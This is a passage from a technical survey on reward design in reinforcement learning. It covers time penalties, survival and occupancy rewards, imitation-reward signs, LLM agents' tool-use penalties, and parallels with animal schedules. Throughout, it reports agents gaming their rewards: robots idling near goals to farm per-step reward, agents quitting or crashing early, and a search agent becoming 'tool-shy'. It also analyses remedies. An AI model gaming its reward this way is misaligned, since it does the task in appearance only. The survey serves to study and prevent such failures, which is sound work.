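Li and Shi advise designers to penalise specific bad actions and never a lack of progress, because an agent can avoid every unproductive step by taking no steps. This advice may be too strict when success also earns a reward. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) compares a game-playing agent trained with and without a penalty that appears to target unproductive steps. With the penalty, the agent won 57.8% of its games and took 30.3 actions per episode. Without it, the agent won 39.1% and took 33.8. The comparison used only one training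 run per setting.

#### When a charge reduces accuracy

In *ProMMSearchAgent*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran one of the clearest tests of a penalty for using tools. Their agent answers questions about images and can search the web. They trained one version without a penalty and another with a penalty that reduced the reward for a correct answer by 10% if the agent had searched at all. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each version searched and the percentage it answered correctly.

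| Test | Searched, no charge | Searched, charge | Correct, no charge | Correct, charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FVQA-test | 99.9 | 83.4 | 61.6 | 56.9 |
| InfoSeek | 100 | 83.2 | 52.1 | 49.7 |
| SimpleVQA | 99.0 | 63.4 | 58.5 | 54.7 |
| LiveVQA | 100 | 88.4 | 32.3 | 29.1 |
| MMSearch | 100 | 91.2 | 58.5 | 48.2 |

The penalty reduced both searching and accuracy on all five tests, and Yan and colleagues call the resulting policy "tool-shy". On MMSearch, the penalized agent skipped the search on only 8.8% of questions, but its accuracy fell by 10.3 percentage points, so it must also have done worse on some questions where it did search. Chance may explain part of this, since the test has only 171 questions.

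A more selective reward avoided most of the loss in accuracy. Before training, the researchers had the model attempt each question eight times without tools. If it failed every time, they marked the question as requiring a search. The agent then earned extra reward for searching on those questions and for answering the others directly. On SimpleVQA, it searched on 74.7% of questions and reached 58.6% accuracy, about the same as the agent trained without a search penalty, which almost always searched.

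An agent can also stop using a tool completely. In *Look Closer, Look Back, or Wait for Agentic Streaming Video Understanding*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained agents to answer questions about live video. The agents could zoom in, look back at earlier footage or wait for more. The reward penalized them for the amount of visual data they used and included a bonus when a tool's result made the correct answer more likely.

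Without that bonus, the smaller of two models never zoomed in, and its overall accuracy was 57.8% instead of 62.6%. On questions that could require waiting, its accuracy was 34.7% instead of 50.7%. Blurry recent frames are often enough to guess a multiple-choice answer, so the model has less reason to accept a penalty for a closer look. Both versions included the penalty, so the experiment doesn't show how the agent would have behaved without one.

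#### Charging only for success

Some designs remove the incentive to give up by applying the time penalty only to successful attempts. *RetroAgent* (2026) describes an agent that plans how to make a molecule from available ingredients. A complete plan earns 1 point, minus up to 0.3 for making more than 20 calls to a chemistry model and up to 0.3 for an overlong plan. A failure earns −1, or −1.5 if the agent never made a valid tool call. Since a failure after 5 calls receives the same reward as one after 50, the agent gains nothing by quitting early.

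*Bench2Robust* (2026) uses a similar rule for agents that call software tools. The reward for completing a task starts at 1 and falls by 0.02 for each step after the twelfth, reaching a minimum of 0.3 at step 47. An incomplete task earns at most 0.3 in partial credit, so a slow success earns at least as much as the best failure, although a separate penalty for repeating the same call can make a success earn less than a failure. The drawback is that the agent earns nothing for correctly recognising that a task is impossible, so the designers had to teach it to stop by other means.

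Charging for searches only when the answer is correct, as Yan and colleagues did, doesn't prevent guessing. With a 10% charge, the agent gets more reward on average by skipping the search whenever its chance of being right without it is more than 90% of its chance with it. *SAAS* (2026) charges for searches only when the answer is completely correct, and therefore also exempts questions where it is unclear whether the model needs to search.

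Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, adjust the charge to the difficulty of the question. The agent attempts each question 16 times, at least twice without tools. If d is the fraction of attempts that fail, the reward for an attempt with c tool calls is multiplied by:

d + (1 − d) × e^(−β(c − c_min))

Here c_min is the fewest calls in any correct attempt, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Extra calls can reduce the reward by at most about 6% if 15 of the 16 attempts fail, and the full penalty applies if all 16 succeed.

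A 7-billion-parameter model trained with this method averaged 2.08 tool calls per factual question, compared with 2.87 with ordinary GRPO. The average answer-quality score rose from 46.8 to 51.6. On mathematics problems, the agent made about one call per problem with either method, and its accuracy rose from 60.2% to 63.5%. The method also changes other parts of training, so the penalty may not have caused the improvement in answers.

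*OTC* (2025) reports an even larger reduction in tool calls, up to 68.3%, at similar accuracy. Its reward favours the correct attempts that use the fewest calls. Overall, agents became more efficient when the penalty mainly affected how successful attempts ranked against each other, and did worse when it made an early guess or failure more attractive.

### How to set the penalty

The following procedure applies to robots and, with some changes, to language-model agents:

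1. List every way in which an episode can end. If only success and the time limit can end it, a penalty of 1 per step is enough. Crashes, illegal moves and early answers all need attention.

2. Before training, run the untrained agent for about 20,000 steps and count its successes. If there are fewer than 10, try other time limits or make the task easier at first. Vasan and colleagues suggest starting with a loose definition of success and tightening it later. Another option is to start close to the goal. Oppliger and colleagues did this with their guiding reward, starting crystals within 15 degrees of the target and widening the range by 15 degrees whenever the success rate passed 90%. For a language-model agent, check how many tasks it solves at least once in a group of attempts, and don't charge for time on the rest.

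3. Make every exit except success cost slightly more than the remaining time. If the time limit is part of the task, this means a failure penalty just above the time penalty per step multiplied by the number of steps left. A wolf that crashes at the start of a 60-second game should lose a little over 6 points, and one that crashes with 10 seconds left should lose a little over 1. If the algorithm treats the limit as a truncation, use d/(1 − γ) instead, where d is the time penalty per step. A much larger failure penalty can make the agent too timid, because waiting for time to run out may then be better than risking an accident.

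4. If possible, remove the exit altogether by treating a failure like one of Vasan and colleagues' timeouts. A wolf that hits the rock would return to its starting position, with the sheep still free and the penalties still adding up. For a language-model agent, which has to be able to answer, charge only successful attempts and keep the charge small on difficult questions.

5. During training, record the success rate and plot the lengths of successful and failed episodes separately. Shorter successes mean that the agent is becoming more efficient. If failures get shorter while the success rate stays flat or falls, the agent is learning to quit. The average return can hide this, since a wolf that switches from hopeless 20-second chases to immediate crashes improves its return from −2 to −1.

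## Paying for time spent in good states, by design or by accident

An occupancy reward, like the contact reward in the previous section, suits tasks in which the agent should stay somewhere, such as holding an arm on a target. The sooner the agent arrives and the less often it leaves, the more reward it collects. It works badly when the task has a finish, because an agent that finishes stops collecting reward. Designers can also create this problem by accident. A reward function learned from an expert's behaviour may turn out to be positive everywhere, which rewards the agent for not finishing.

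### When finishing ends the payments

Suppose an agent earns w on every step it waits beside its goal and a single reward R for finishing, which ends the episode. Waiting forever is worth w/(1 − γ), so the agent does better never to finish if:

w > R(1 − γ)

At γ = 0.99, w only has to exceed 1% of R. Without discounting, any positive w is enough if the agent can wait long enough.

A hobbyist used Unity, a game engine, to train a simulated robot to carry butter across a counter to a plate. The robot received a reward of 2 for delivering the butter and a penalty of 2 for falling to the floor, and either event ended the session. It also received a penalty of 0.05 on every frame and 0.15 for hitting an obstacle. To guide the robot, the hobbyist added a reward on every frame for being close to the plate. The robot drove as close as it could and stopped there, so the session continued and it kept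 collecting the reward.

The hobbyist solved the problem by lowering the weight on closeness to a final value of 0.075. The table compares this weight with two higher ones chosen for illustration. Its figures assume a closeness score of 1 right beside the plate and subtract the time penalty of 0.05.

| Weight on closeness | Net reward per frame beside the plate | Frames of waiting worth 2, no discounting | Frames of waiting worth 2, γ = 0.99 |
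|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 8 | 9 |
| 0.15 | 0.10 | 20 | 23 |
| 0.075 | 0.025 | 80 | 161 |

At 50 frames per second, 20 frames is less than half a second. Even with the final weight, waiting forever at a closeness score of 1 would be worth 2.5 at γ = 0.99, slightly more than delivering the butter. The robot performed well with this weight, perhaps because its score beside the plate was below 1. When the score is below about 0.93, delivering is better than waiting forever, and when it is below 0.67, waiting loses points.

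A safer design rewards the robot for getting closer rather than for being close. A robot that stands still earns nothing from this term, and one that backs away loses what it gained. This is potential-based shaping, so the designer should also set the potential to zero when the session ends.

The same hobbyist's first project was an arm that held a pancake in a pan. The arm earned a small reward for every frame until the pancake hit the floor. The hobbyist expected it to keep the pancake in the pan, but it learned to fling the pancake as far as possible and collect reward while the pancake was in the air.

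Holding the pancake would have earned more reward, so the arm was stuck at a local optimum. A pancake that slips from a height of 1 metre lands in about 0.45 seconds, while one thrown upwards from there at 5 metres per second takes about 1.2 seconds. Each slightly harder throw earns slightly more, so an arm can improve its throw gradually, but holding earns more than throwing only after the arm has learned to balance the pancake. The hobbyist added a reward for keeping the pancake near the centre of the pan, and the arm then held it until the end of the session.

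Better exploration might also have helped the arm, but not the butter robot, for which waiting really was the best policy.

### Reaching a goal and staying there

Rewarding only arrival can cause the opposite problem. In *Survival Reinforcement Learning*, Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots to reach any given goal position. For each future step, their algorithm estimates the probability that the robot has not yet reached the goal. It then minimizes the discounted sum of these probabilities. This is equivalent to a penalty of 1 per step until the robot first touches the goal region, so nothing that happens afterwards affects this sum.

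A humanoid trained this way lunged at the goal at full speed and fell on arrival. With the largest networks, it reached the goal in 100% of episodes but spent almost none of the 1,000 steps there. An arm that had to push a cube to a target hit the cube so hard that it slid past. The cube reached the target in about 90% of episodes but spent almost no time there. Increasing the networks from 4 layers to 32 greatly improved both robots' success rates but did not make the humanoid or the cube stay at the goal.

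The four-legged ant had much less trouble, because it can recover from arriving too fast and a humanoid usually can't. The ant overshot the goal a little, turned round and spent more than 800 of the 1,000 steps there.

To correct this, Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues counted the goal as reached only after k consecutive steps inside the region. With k = 32, the humanoid slowed down as it approached, kept its balance and spent nearly 600 steps at the goal. With k = 20, the arm came close to the maximum on both measures.

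They also measured how often robots were outside the goal after completing the required stretch, and took the highest rate at any point in the episode. With k = 1, this was about 100% for both robots. For the arm, whose cube stays in place once at rest, the rate fell to 30% at k = 4 and almost 0% at k = 32. For the humanoid, which has to keep balancing, it stayed near 100% up to k = 8, then fell to 75% at k = 16 and 43% at k = 32.

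This rate gives a lower limit on the time spent at the goal:

average steps at the goal ≥ (1 − p) × (H − T)

Here p is the rate, H is the episode length and T is the average number of steps before the robot completes the stretch. If T were 100 for the humanoid, a p of 0.43 would guarantee an average of at least 513 steps at the goal. In the experiments, the actual time at the goal was close to this lower bound.

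The humanoid's reward is still a time penalty, but with a stricter condition for finishing. Designers can use the same condition with an ordinary time penalty. The arm trained with a time penalty in the previous section had to be almost still at the target, which serves a similar purpose. The required stretch of time depends on the robot, because it has to be long enough that the robot can't complete it while falling over.

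Falls also cause problems for algorithms that directly maximise time spent at the goal. In contrastive reinforcement learning, the agent learns to recognise which later states tend to follow from an action. If the robot falls and the episode ends, there are no later states to learn from. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) finds that this causes a systematic overestimate.

For example, suppose one action puts a robot at the goal for 8 of its next 10 steps, after which it falls. Another action puts it at the goal half the time, and it never falls. At γ = 0.99, the robot spends only about 8% of its discounted future at the goal after the first action, compared with 50% after the second. But an algorithm that considers only the recorded steps rates the first action higher, because 80% of those steps are at the goal. *Arrive and Survive* corrects for the missing time after the fall, using only the signal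 that the robot has failed. This improved both survival and goal-reaching in navigation and walking tasks.

### Bounded rewards and fixed-length episodes

Tasks in the DeepMind Control Suite, the collection by Tassa and colleagues that includes Reacher, have no finish, so an agent never has to choose between staying in a good state and finishing. As in Half Cheetah, this also means that subtracting a constant from every reward does not change the best policy, even if the rewards become negative. In Reacher, subtracting 1 would replace a reward for being on target with a penalty for being off it.

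Keeping rewards between 0 and 1 helps designers combine several requirements. A function called `tolerance()` returns 1 when a quantity, such as the robot's height, is within the desired range, and less when it is outside. Since each result is between 0 and 1, so is the average or product of several. If a robot stands still and scores 1 for being upright but 0 for movement, the average is 0.5 and the product is 0. Multiplying therefore removes the reward for standing still, but it also gives an untrained robot less guidance, because while one term is 0, improving the others doesn't change the reward.

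The main disadvantage of fixed-length episodes is wasted experience. A robot that falls at step 50 and can't get up spends the other 950 steps on the floor. Ending the episode would let it try again immediately.

The suite is still in use. *V-Simba* (2026), which trains agents from camera images, calls it a standard benchmark and tests on 18 of its tasks, leaving out the easy ones.

### How a learned reward acquires a sign

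Adversarial imitation learning trains an agent to behave like an expert without a hand-written reward. A second network, the discriminator, is trained alongside the agent to tell the expert's recorded steps from the agent's. It estimates the probability D that a step came from the expert, and a formula converts D into the agent's reward.

Three common formulas all give more reward for a higher D, but their signs differ:

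| Formula | Reward at D = 0.1 | Reward at D = 0.5 | Reward at D = 0.9 | Effect when episodes can end early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive: −ln(1 − D) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 | Hidden survival bonus |
| Negative: ln D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 | Hidden time penalty |
| Neutral: ln D − ln(1 − D) | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 | Depends on how well the agent imitates |

Designers chose these formulas for mathematical reasons that assume episodes of equal length. When an agent can end the episode, the reward's sign also matters. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) drew attention to the problem and illustrated it with a three-state task.

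The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, where the episode ends. Suppose that the agent instead moves from state 1 to state 2, back to state 1, to state 2 again and then to the goal. The expert never moves back, so with the positive formula that step earns about 0. But the agent earns the reward for moving from state 1 to state 2 twice. If a is that reward and b is the reward for the final step, the returns are:

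expert's route = a + γb

detour = a + γ²a + γ³b

The expert's route is better only if a < b(1 − γ²)/γ. At γ = 0.99, a must be less than about 2% of b.

A perfectly trained discriminator produces rewards far from this. Half of the expert's steps and half of the agent's go from state 1 to state 2, so D is 0.5 for that step and a is 0.69. Half of the expert's steps but only a quarter of the agent's lead to the goal, so D is 2/3 and b is 1.10. (Kostrikov and colleagues give 0.3 and 0.477, the same values with base-10 logarithms.) The detour has a return of 2.44, compared with 1.78 for the expert's route.

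An agent that went back and forth forever would earn about 35. It would never take the final step, so the discriminator would learn that only the expert takes it and would raise b. But b would have to exceed about 34 for finishing to earn more, which requires D to be within about 10⁻¹⁵ of 1. In practice, designers cap the reward to keep training stable, so finishing is unlikely ever to earn more than going back and forth.

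Jena and colleagues made a similar calculation for an expert's route of any length, assuming that every expert action earns the same reward and every other action earns 0. An agent that follows the expert until the last step, then alternates between wrong and right actions, does better than the expert if γ is at least 0.618. Nearly all designers use a γ well above this.

Kostrikov and colleagues found the same failure with a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block or push one block next to another. With the positive formula, the arm completely failed to imitate the expert, even with 600 demonstrations.

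### A discriminator that learned nothing

On tasks where staying alive matters, the positive formula can succeed just because it rewards survival. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5, so the agent earned a constant 0.69 per step and received no information from the expert. It still scored around 1,000 on Hopper, which was about a third of the expert's score and better than an agent trained to copy the expert's recorded actions.

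A Hopper that stands still for a full episode also scores about 1,000. The agent may therefore have learned to do little more than stand, but a Hopper that moved forwards and fell earlier could earn the same score.

Jena and colleagues repeated the test with a constant negative reward on small grid-world tasks. In an empty room, where only reaching the goal ended the episode, the agent succeeded every time. In another task, it had to open the red one of four doors, but opening any of them ended the episode. It succeeded 38% of the time, not far above the 25% expected from opening whichever door was nearest.

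Anyone testing an imitation method can run the same control. If an agent trained on the constant score does nearly as well as one trained on the learned score, the sign of the formula probably accounts for most of the result.

### Comparing the remedies

Kostrikov and colleagues address this by learning a reward for having finished. After each termination, their algorithm adds an artificial state that repeats forever, and the discriminator scores this state like any other. The state gets a high reward if the expert finishes quickly, because it is then common in the expert's data. It gets a low reward if the agent keeps falling while the expert stays balanced, because it then appears mostly in the agent's data. With this change, the robot arm quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations.

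Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) ran the largest test of this remedy, training more than 500,000 agents for *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* In five of their ten tasks, episodes varied in length, and better behaviour made them longer. The positive formula did much better than the others on these tasks, but adding the artificial state removed its advantage. Orsini and colleagues conclude that the hidden bonus, not imitation, had produced much of the learning.

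The remedy works less well when an episode can end in several ways. The artificial state has the same description after every ending, so the discriminator can't give it a lower score after a wrong ending. At γ = 0.99, a reward of r at each step in that state is worth 99r in total, so one wrong action just before it has little effect on the agent's return.

Jena and colleagues instead recommend the neutral formula. An agent that goes in circles loses reward for its wrong actions, which cancels what it gains from the right ones. They compared success rates on five grid-world tasks, using three training runs per method:

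| Task | Positive | Negative | Learned reward for finishing | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Find a key and unlock a door | 0% | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Open the red door out of four | 0% | 93% | 26% | 97% |
| Open a red door, then a blue one | 0% | 83% | 70% | 91% |
| Reach the goal without touching lava | 0% | 85% | 76% | 97% |

In the last three tasks, the agent can also end the episode by failing. The neutral formula did best on all three, although its lead over the negative formula is small given how few runs there were.

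The result does not hold for walking robots. Wang (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, tested eight formulas on six tasks with the PPO algorithm. The table gives the scores for the three formulas above, where 1 is roughly the expert's level.

| Formula | Half Cheetah | Reacher | Bipedal Walker | Ant | Hopper | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1.10 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 1.10 | 1.01 | 1.07 |
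| Neutral | 1.11 | 0.91 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Negative | 1.10 | 0.89 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

All eight formulas worked in Half Cheetah and this version of Reacher, which have fixed-length episodes. In the other four tasks, where a fall ends the episode, the neutral formula did little better than the negative one.

The likely reason is that the neutral formula isn't neutral early in training. The discriminator can easily distinguish an untrained agent from the expert, so D is low, nearly every reward is negative and the agent gains by falling. Jena and colleagues' argument against this compares the expert with an agent that already imitates it on every step but the last, which an untrained agent can't do. The learning algorithm also matters, since the neutral formula worked very well on Bipedal Walker with TD3 instead of PPO.

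Wang's results with other formulas suggest that the size of the hidden bonus matters as well as its sign. D itself worked as the reward on all six tasks, but e^D, which is never less than 1, failed on Ant and reached only 0.56 on Hopper and 0.24 on Walker2D. Wang suspects the cause is the guaranteed reward of 1, which the agent earns even for behaviour nothing like the expert's.

Fixed-length episodes remove the effect of the reward's sign. The documentation for imitation, a library of imitation-learning algorithms, strongly recommends them for comparing methods. It notes that when episode length varies, an algorithm can solve Cart Pole or Mountain Car by learning a single bit, the sign of the reward. A learned reward for finishing doesn't prevent this, but only lets every algorithm benefit equally from the information the termination rule reveals.

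By default, the library therefore stops with an error when someone tries to train an adversarial method on episodes of varying length. Users can override this, for example when the termination rule reveals little about the task. If a robot has to solve a Rubik's cube, ending the episode when it falls over reveals almost nothing about how to solve the cube.

Fixed episode lengths can make learning harder. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, used them for simulated robots, a choice they describe as consistent with earlier work. They did not use them for MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, because fixed lengths made performance significantly worse.

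### Current practice

Some recent projects keep episodes of varying length and deliberately choose the sign of the reward. Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation*, trained simulated road users to behave like real ones. A vehicle's episode ended if it crashed or left the road. They used the neutral formula, but the discriminator was usually right, which made the average reward negative. As a result, agents tended to end their episodes as quickly as possible.

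In earlier work, the team had added a constant of 5 to every reward. The same constant has a different effect with each discriminator, because a more accurate one gives lower scores and so leaves less reason to avoid crashing. The new method recalculates the constant in each round of training:

constant = target average reward − current average score

With an older model, this reduced vehicle collisions from 1.09% to 0.67% on one dataset and from 1.38% to 0.70% on another. The average error in position after 10 seconds barely changed on the first dataset and rose from 8.5 to 9.1 metres on the second.

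The target average was 9 for one dataset and 33 for the other. With a γ of 0.95, an average reward of 9 gives a discounted future return of about 180, all of which a vehicle loses if it crashes. The original constant can change which policy earns the most, although Konstantinidis and colleagues describe it as encouraging survival without changing which behavior the discriminator scores highest. Their tests of different targets are consistent with the best policy changing. As the target rose, vehicles crashed less and at first also drove more realistically. When the target was too high, the position error increased again, as training favored safety over realism.

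For tasks with a finish, designers can make the reward negative instead. Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, improved a large pretrained model that controls a robot arm. Their learned reward has no discriminator. It compares how likely an imitation of the expert would be to take an action with how likely a random policy would be to take it:

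reward = α × (log π(a|s) − log p(a|s))

Here π is the imitating policy, p is the random one and α sets the scale. Expert-like actions earn positive rewards and completing the task ends the episode, so an arm could keep collecting rewards by moving like an expert without ever finishing. To prevent this, Scherer and colleagues subtract the highest reward in the demonstrations from each reward and clip the result so that it is always negative. The reward becomes a time penalty that is smaller when the arm moves as the expert would.

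On a simulated threading task, this raised the success rate from 14% to 92%. A comparison agent with the same starting policy and data, but a constant penalty of 1 per step, ended at 0%. The two agents also differed in how strongly training held them to the starting policy, so the reward may not account for the whole gap. The experiments didn't test the learned reward without the shift, so they don't show how often the arm would have put off finishing.

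## How far the comparison with interval schedules in animals holds

Interval schedules give animals food partly according to elapsed time. Experiments suggest that these schedules affect how fast an animal works and may also affect whether it stops working once it no longer wants the food. If rewards for elapsed time had the same effect on machines, a robot trained with a survival bonus might continue its routine after the reason for it had gone. However, a survival bonus differs from an interval schedule in an important way, and the animal evidence is less settled than it looked in the 1980s.

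### Ratio, interval and fixed-time schedules

On a ratio schedule, food arrives after a number of responses, such as lever presses. With a random ratio of 20, each press has a 1 in 20 chance of producing food, so a rat that presses twice as fast gets twice as much. On an interval schedule, food becomes available after some time, and the rat collects it with its next press. Perez and Dickinson (2019), in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, compare this to nectar, which runs out when an animal takes it and then regenerates. On a fixed-time schedule, food arrives at set times whatever the animal does.

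Let B be the number of presses per minute and Y the number of rewards per minute. For the ratio schedule, Y = B/20. For a random interval averaging t minutes, a widely accepted formula is:

Y = B/(tB + a)

The value of a depends on the animal's pattern of pressing. If the animal presses at random moments, a is 1, because food takes t minutes on average to become available and the next press comes 1/B minutes later on average. The table uses a = 1 and an average interval of 60 seconds.

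| Presses per minute | Rewards per minute, ratio of 20 | Rewards per minute, random interval of 60 s | Rewards per minute, fixed time of 60 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 60 | 3.00 | 0.98 | 1 |

A rat that speeds up from 10 to 60 presses per minute gets six times as much food on the ratio schedule, but only 8% more on the interval schedule. These settings are realistic, since *The Effect of Ratio and Interval Training on Pavlovian-Instrumental Transfer in Mice* used both in its experiment.

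Interval schedules also favour pausing. On the interval schedule, the next press has a 1.7% chance of producing food after a 1-second pause and a 63% chance after a one-minute pause. On the ratio schedule, the chance is 5% after any pause.

### Two tests of goal-directed control

A rat may press a lever to get food, or out of habit because the lever is there. Psychologists call behaviour goal-directed if it adjusts when its outcome loses value or no longer depends on the behaviour, and habitual if it persists regardless.

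One test is outcome devaluation. In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of pellet, either sugar or grain, and gave them the other kind for free. They then took the lever away and made the rats ill after they ate one kind of pellet, until the rats refused it. When the lever came back, it produced no food, so the rats could not learn anything new by pressing it. Rats pressed less if they now refused the pellet they had earned than if they refused the free one. They must therefore have learned which food the lever produced and used that knowledge.

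The other test, contingency degradation, leaves the food's value alone and breaks its link with the action. The action-outcome contingency can be written as a difference between two probabilities:

contingency = P(outcome if the animal acts) − P(outcome if it does not)

Bernard Balleine and Dickinson trained rats on a random ratio of 20, so each press had a 0.05 chance of producing food. They then added free food, with a 0.05 chance in each second without a press, which reduced the contingency between pressing and food to zero. A rat might also press less because it is busy eating, so some rats got free food of a different kind from the food they earned. These rats pressed more than those whose free food was the same kind, which suggests that the loss of contingency itself reduced pressing.

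### Why interval schedules might produce habits

Several early devaluation experiments found no effect. Perez and Dickinson point out that these experiments all used interval schedules, whereas the successful 1981 experiment used a ratio schedule.

Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams compared ratio and interval schedules in rats in 1983. Rats on different schedules normally receive different amounts of food, so one comparison matched ratio-trained and interval-trained partners on the chance of food per press, and another matched them on how often they received food. The researchers then devalued the food for half of the rats by pairing it with illness. In both comparisons, devaluation reduced pressing by the ratio-trained rats but not by the interval-trained ones. Several other laboratories have since replicated this effect of the schedule.

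Dickinson's explanation, which Perez and Dickinson turned into a mathematical model, is that goal-directed control depends on the correlation between an animal's rate of responding and its rate of reward. In the model, the animal remembers the last 400 seconds as 20 samples of 20 seconds each. It counts the presses and rewards in each sample and calculates the correlation between them. A weighted average of these correlations gives the goal-directed strength g. A separate habit strength h rises when a press produces food and falls when it does not. The chance of a press increases with:

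I × g + h

Here I is 1 if the animal wants the food and 0 if it does not, so devaluation removes g and leaves h. This fits one of the 1983 results, that ratio-trained rats with devalued food pressed about as much as interval-trained rats. In the model's simulations, g reached about 0.4 by the third session of ratio training but was close to zero after the same amount of interval training.

The model also predicts that long training produces habits, because pressing becomes so steady that little variation is left to correlate with reward. Some interval schedules should be exceptions because pressing keeps varying. Rats on a fixed interval pause after each reward and speed up as the next one approaches, and rats trained on two levers with different foods vary their pressing by switching between them. In experiments, both kinds of training kept rats sensitive to devaluation, while rats with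 a single lever on a random interval became insensitive.

### Evidence against a simple link

Garr, Bushra and colleagues (2019), in *Goal-directed control on interval schedules does not depend on the action-outcome correlation*, tested the explanation by varying the correlation between action and outcome across groups of rats on random interval schedules. In the first experiment, rats were goal-directed whether the correlation was strong or weak. In the second, rewards were less frequent, and both groups behaved habitually. A third experiment confirmed that reward frequency mattered. In that experiment, extensive training also made rats goal-directed, the opposite of the usual prediction.

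In a fourth experiment, goal-directed control was stronger and appeared sooner with fixed intervals than with random ones. The rate-correlation model also predicts this, but Garr and colleagues suggest other causes, including how well the animal can predict when food will arrive and how soon food follows the action. Their results don't rule out an effect of the schedule, but they indicate that a weak correlation is a poor predictor of habit.

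Experiments with people have been even less consistent. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to produce habits through long training. In one experiment, students pressed foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks to their wrists. Some had 6 training trials and others 99. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students they had done so. The students with more training were no more likely to keep pressing the pedal for that wrist. A version with a loud noise instead of a shock gave the same result.

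Two of the other experiments repeated the only earlier study that had succeeded. People pressed keys for snacks on a variable interval schedule averaging 10 seconds, for either one day or three, and then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. In the first of these experiments, the three-day group pressed about 8,600 times in training and the one-day group about 1,900, but both groups then reduced their pressing for the unwanted snack to a similar degree.

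De Wit and colleagues caution that longer training might still have worked. People in both groups still pressed for the unwanted snack to some extent, so habits may have been present without growing stronger. The earlier study also took place in a noisy brain scanner, where stress may have made deliberate control harder.

Newer methods have had more success. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* used a game on people's phones and found that longer training reduced sensitivity to devaluation. However, the most engaged players were more likely to remain goal-directed, even though they received more training and rewards. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* produced inflexible responses within about an hour, but about half of the participants in one version of the task had to be excluded, and nobody has yet checked the results against other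 tests of habit.

The amount of training and the schedule therefore probably both affect whether a person or a rat will behave habitually, but neither is enough to predict it. Making a confident prediction about machines from the schedule alone would be unwise.

### Pigeons and superstition

Fixed-time schedules raise the separate question of what an animal learns when its actions have no effect on the reward. B. F. Skinner's *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948) describes hungry pigeons that received food at regular intervals, typically every 15 seconds. Six of the eight each developed a distinctive action and repeated it between deliveries. One turned counter-clockwise, another thrust its head into a corner of the cage, and two swung their heads like pendulums.

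Skinner thought each bird became more likely to repeat whatever it happened to be doing when the food arrived. The next delivery was then more likely to coincide with the same action, which strengthened it further. One bird began hopping from side to side. After Skinner withdrew the food, the bird hopped more than 10,000 times before stopping.

Staddon and Simmelhag ran a later version of the experiment, reported in *The "Superstition" Experiment* (1971), and recorded what pigeons did in each second between food deliveries. Four birds received free food on two schedules, one every 12 seconds and the other at varying intervals averaging 8 seconds. Their behaviour settled into a regular order. Soon after eating, a bird might turn in circles, flap its wings or peck the floor. As the next delivery approached, it almost always pecked at the wall around the food opening until the food arrived.

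This pecking did not start by accident in the way Skinner proposed. In the early sessions, three of the four birds spent most of their time with their heads in the food opening, which was also what they were most often doing when food arrived. On Skinner's account, this should have become the lasting habit, but it stopped abruptly and pecking replaced it. Pigeons naturally peck at food, so Staddon and Simmelhag suggest that the birds were mostly showing food-related behaviour when they expected food. The two researchers note that this does not explain every case. The pattern also changed little when the birds had to peck a key to get food.

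Skinner's explanation fits policy-gradient algorithms better than it fits pigeons, because these algorithms can reinforce an action that merely happened to come before a reward. With more data, however, these accidental effects average out. A robot trained from scratch also has no natural feeding behaviour to revert to. The closest machine parallel to the pigeons' pecking may be training language models with random rewards, which can strengthen a model's existing tendencies.

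### Which schedules the machine rewards resemble

A survival bonus resembles an interval schedule in that extra activity earns little. But a rat on an interval schedule has to press the lever to get any food, as the top row of the earlier table shows, while a robot that can stand without effort collects the full bonus by doing nothing. The bonus itself is therefore closer to food delivered on a fixed-time schedule.

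An animal on a fixed-time schedule cannot lose its food, whereas a robot that falls stops receiving the survival bonus. This adds something like an avoidance schedule, on which an animal responds to prevent or postpone an unpleasant event. How much the robot must do to avoid falling depends on its body. A one-legged robot must keep correcting its balance, much as a rat must keep pressing a lever to postpone shocks, while a robot that is stable at rest only has to refrain from risky movements.

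| Reward | Closest arrangement for an animal | Important difference |
|---|---|---|
| Survival bonus, robot stable at rest | Free food at set times | A risky movement can end the food permanently |
| Survival bonus, robot that must balance | Free food at set times, plus avoidance | The event to avoid is a loss of food, not a shock |
| Time penalty | Escape from something unpleasant | Relief usually requires a long series of actions |
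| Occupancy reward | Free food that arrives only in one part of the cage | Staying there may require skill |

The comparison with avoidance gives little reason to expect pure habit. Perez and Dickinson describe an experiment in which rats pressed a lever to avoid shocks. The researchers later gave some of the rats shocks under morphine, which made the shocks less painful. In a test without shocks, these rats pressed less than the others, so their avoidance was at least partly goal-directed. Adding a signal after each press made the rats press more, but the extra pressing appeared to be habitual.

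Avoidance can also persist for a long time without further shocks. The rate-correlation model explains this by assuming that an animal keeps its last calculated correlation when its memory contains no shocks. A robot that no longer falls is roughly similar if its algorithm discards old experience, as PPO does. Its new data contain few falls from which to learn that falling has become harmless.

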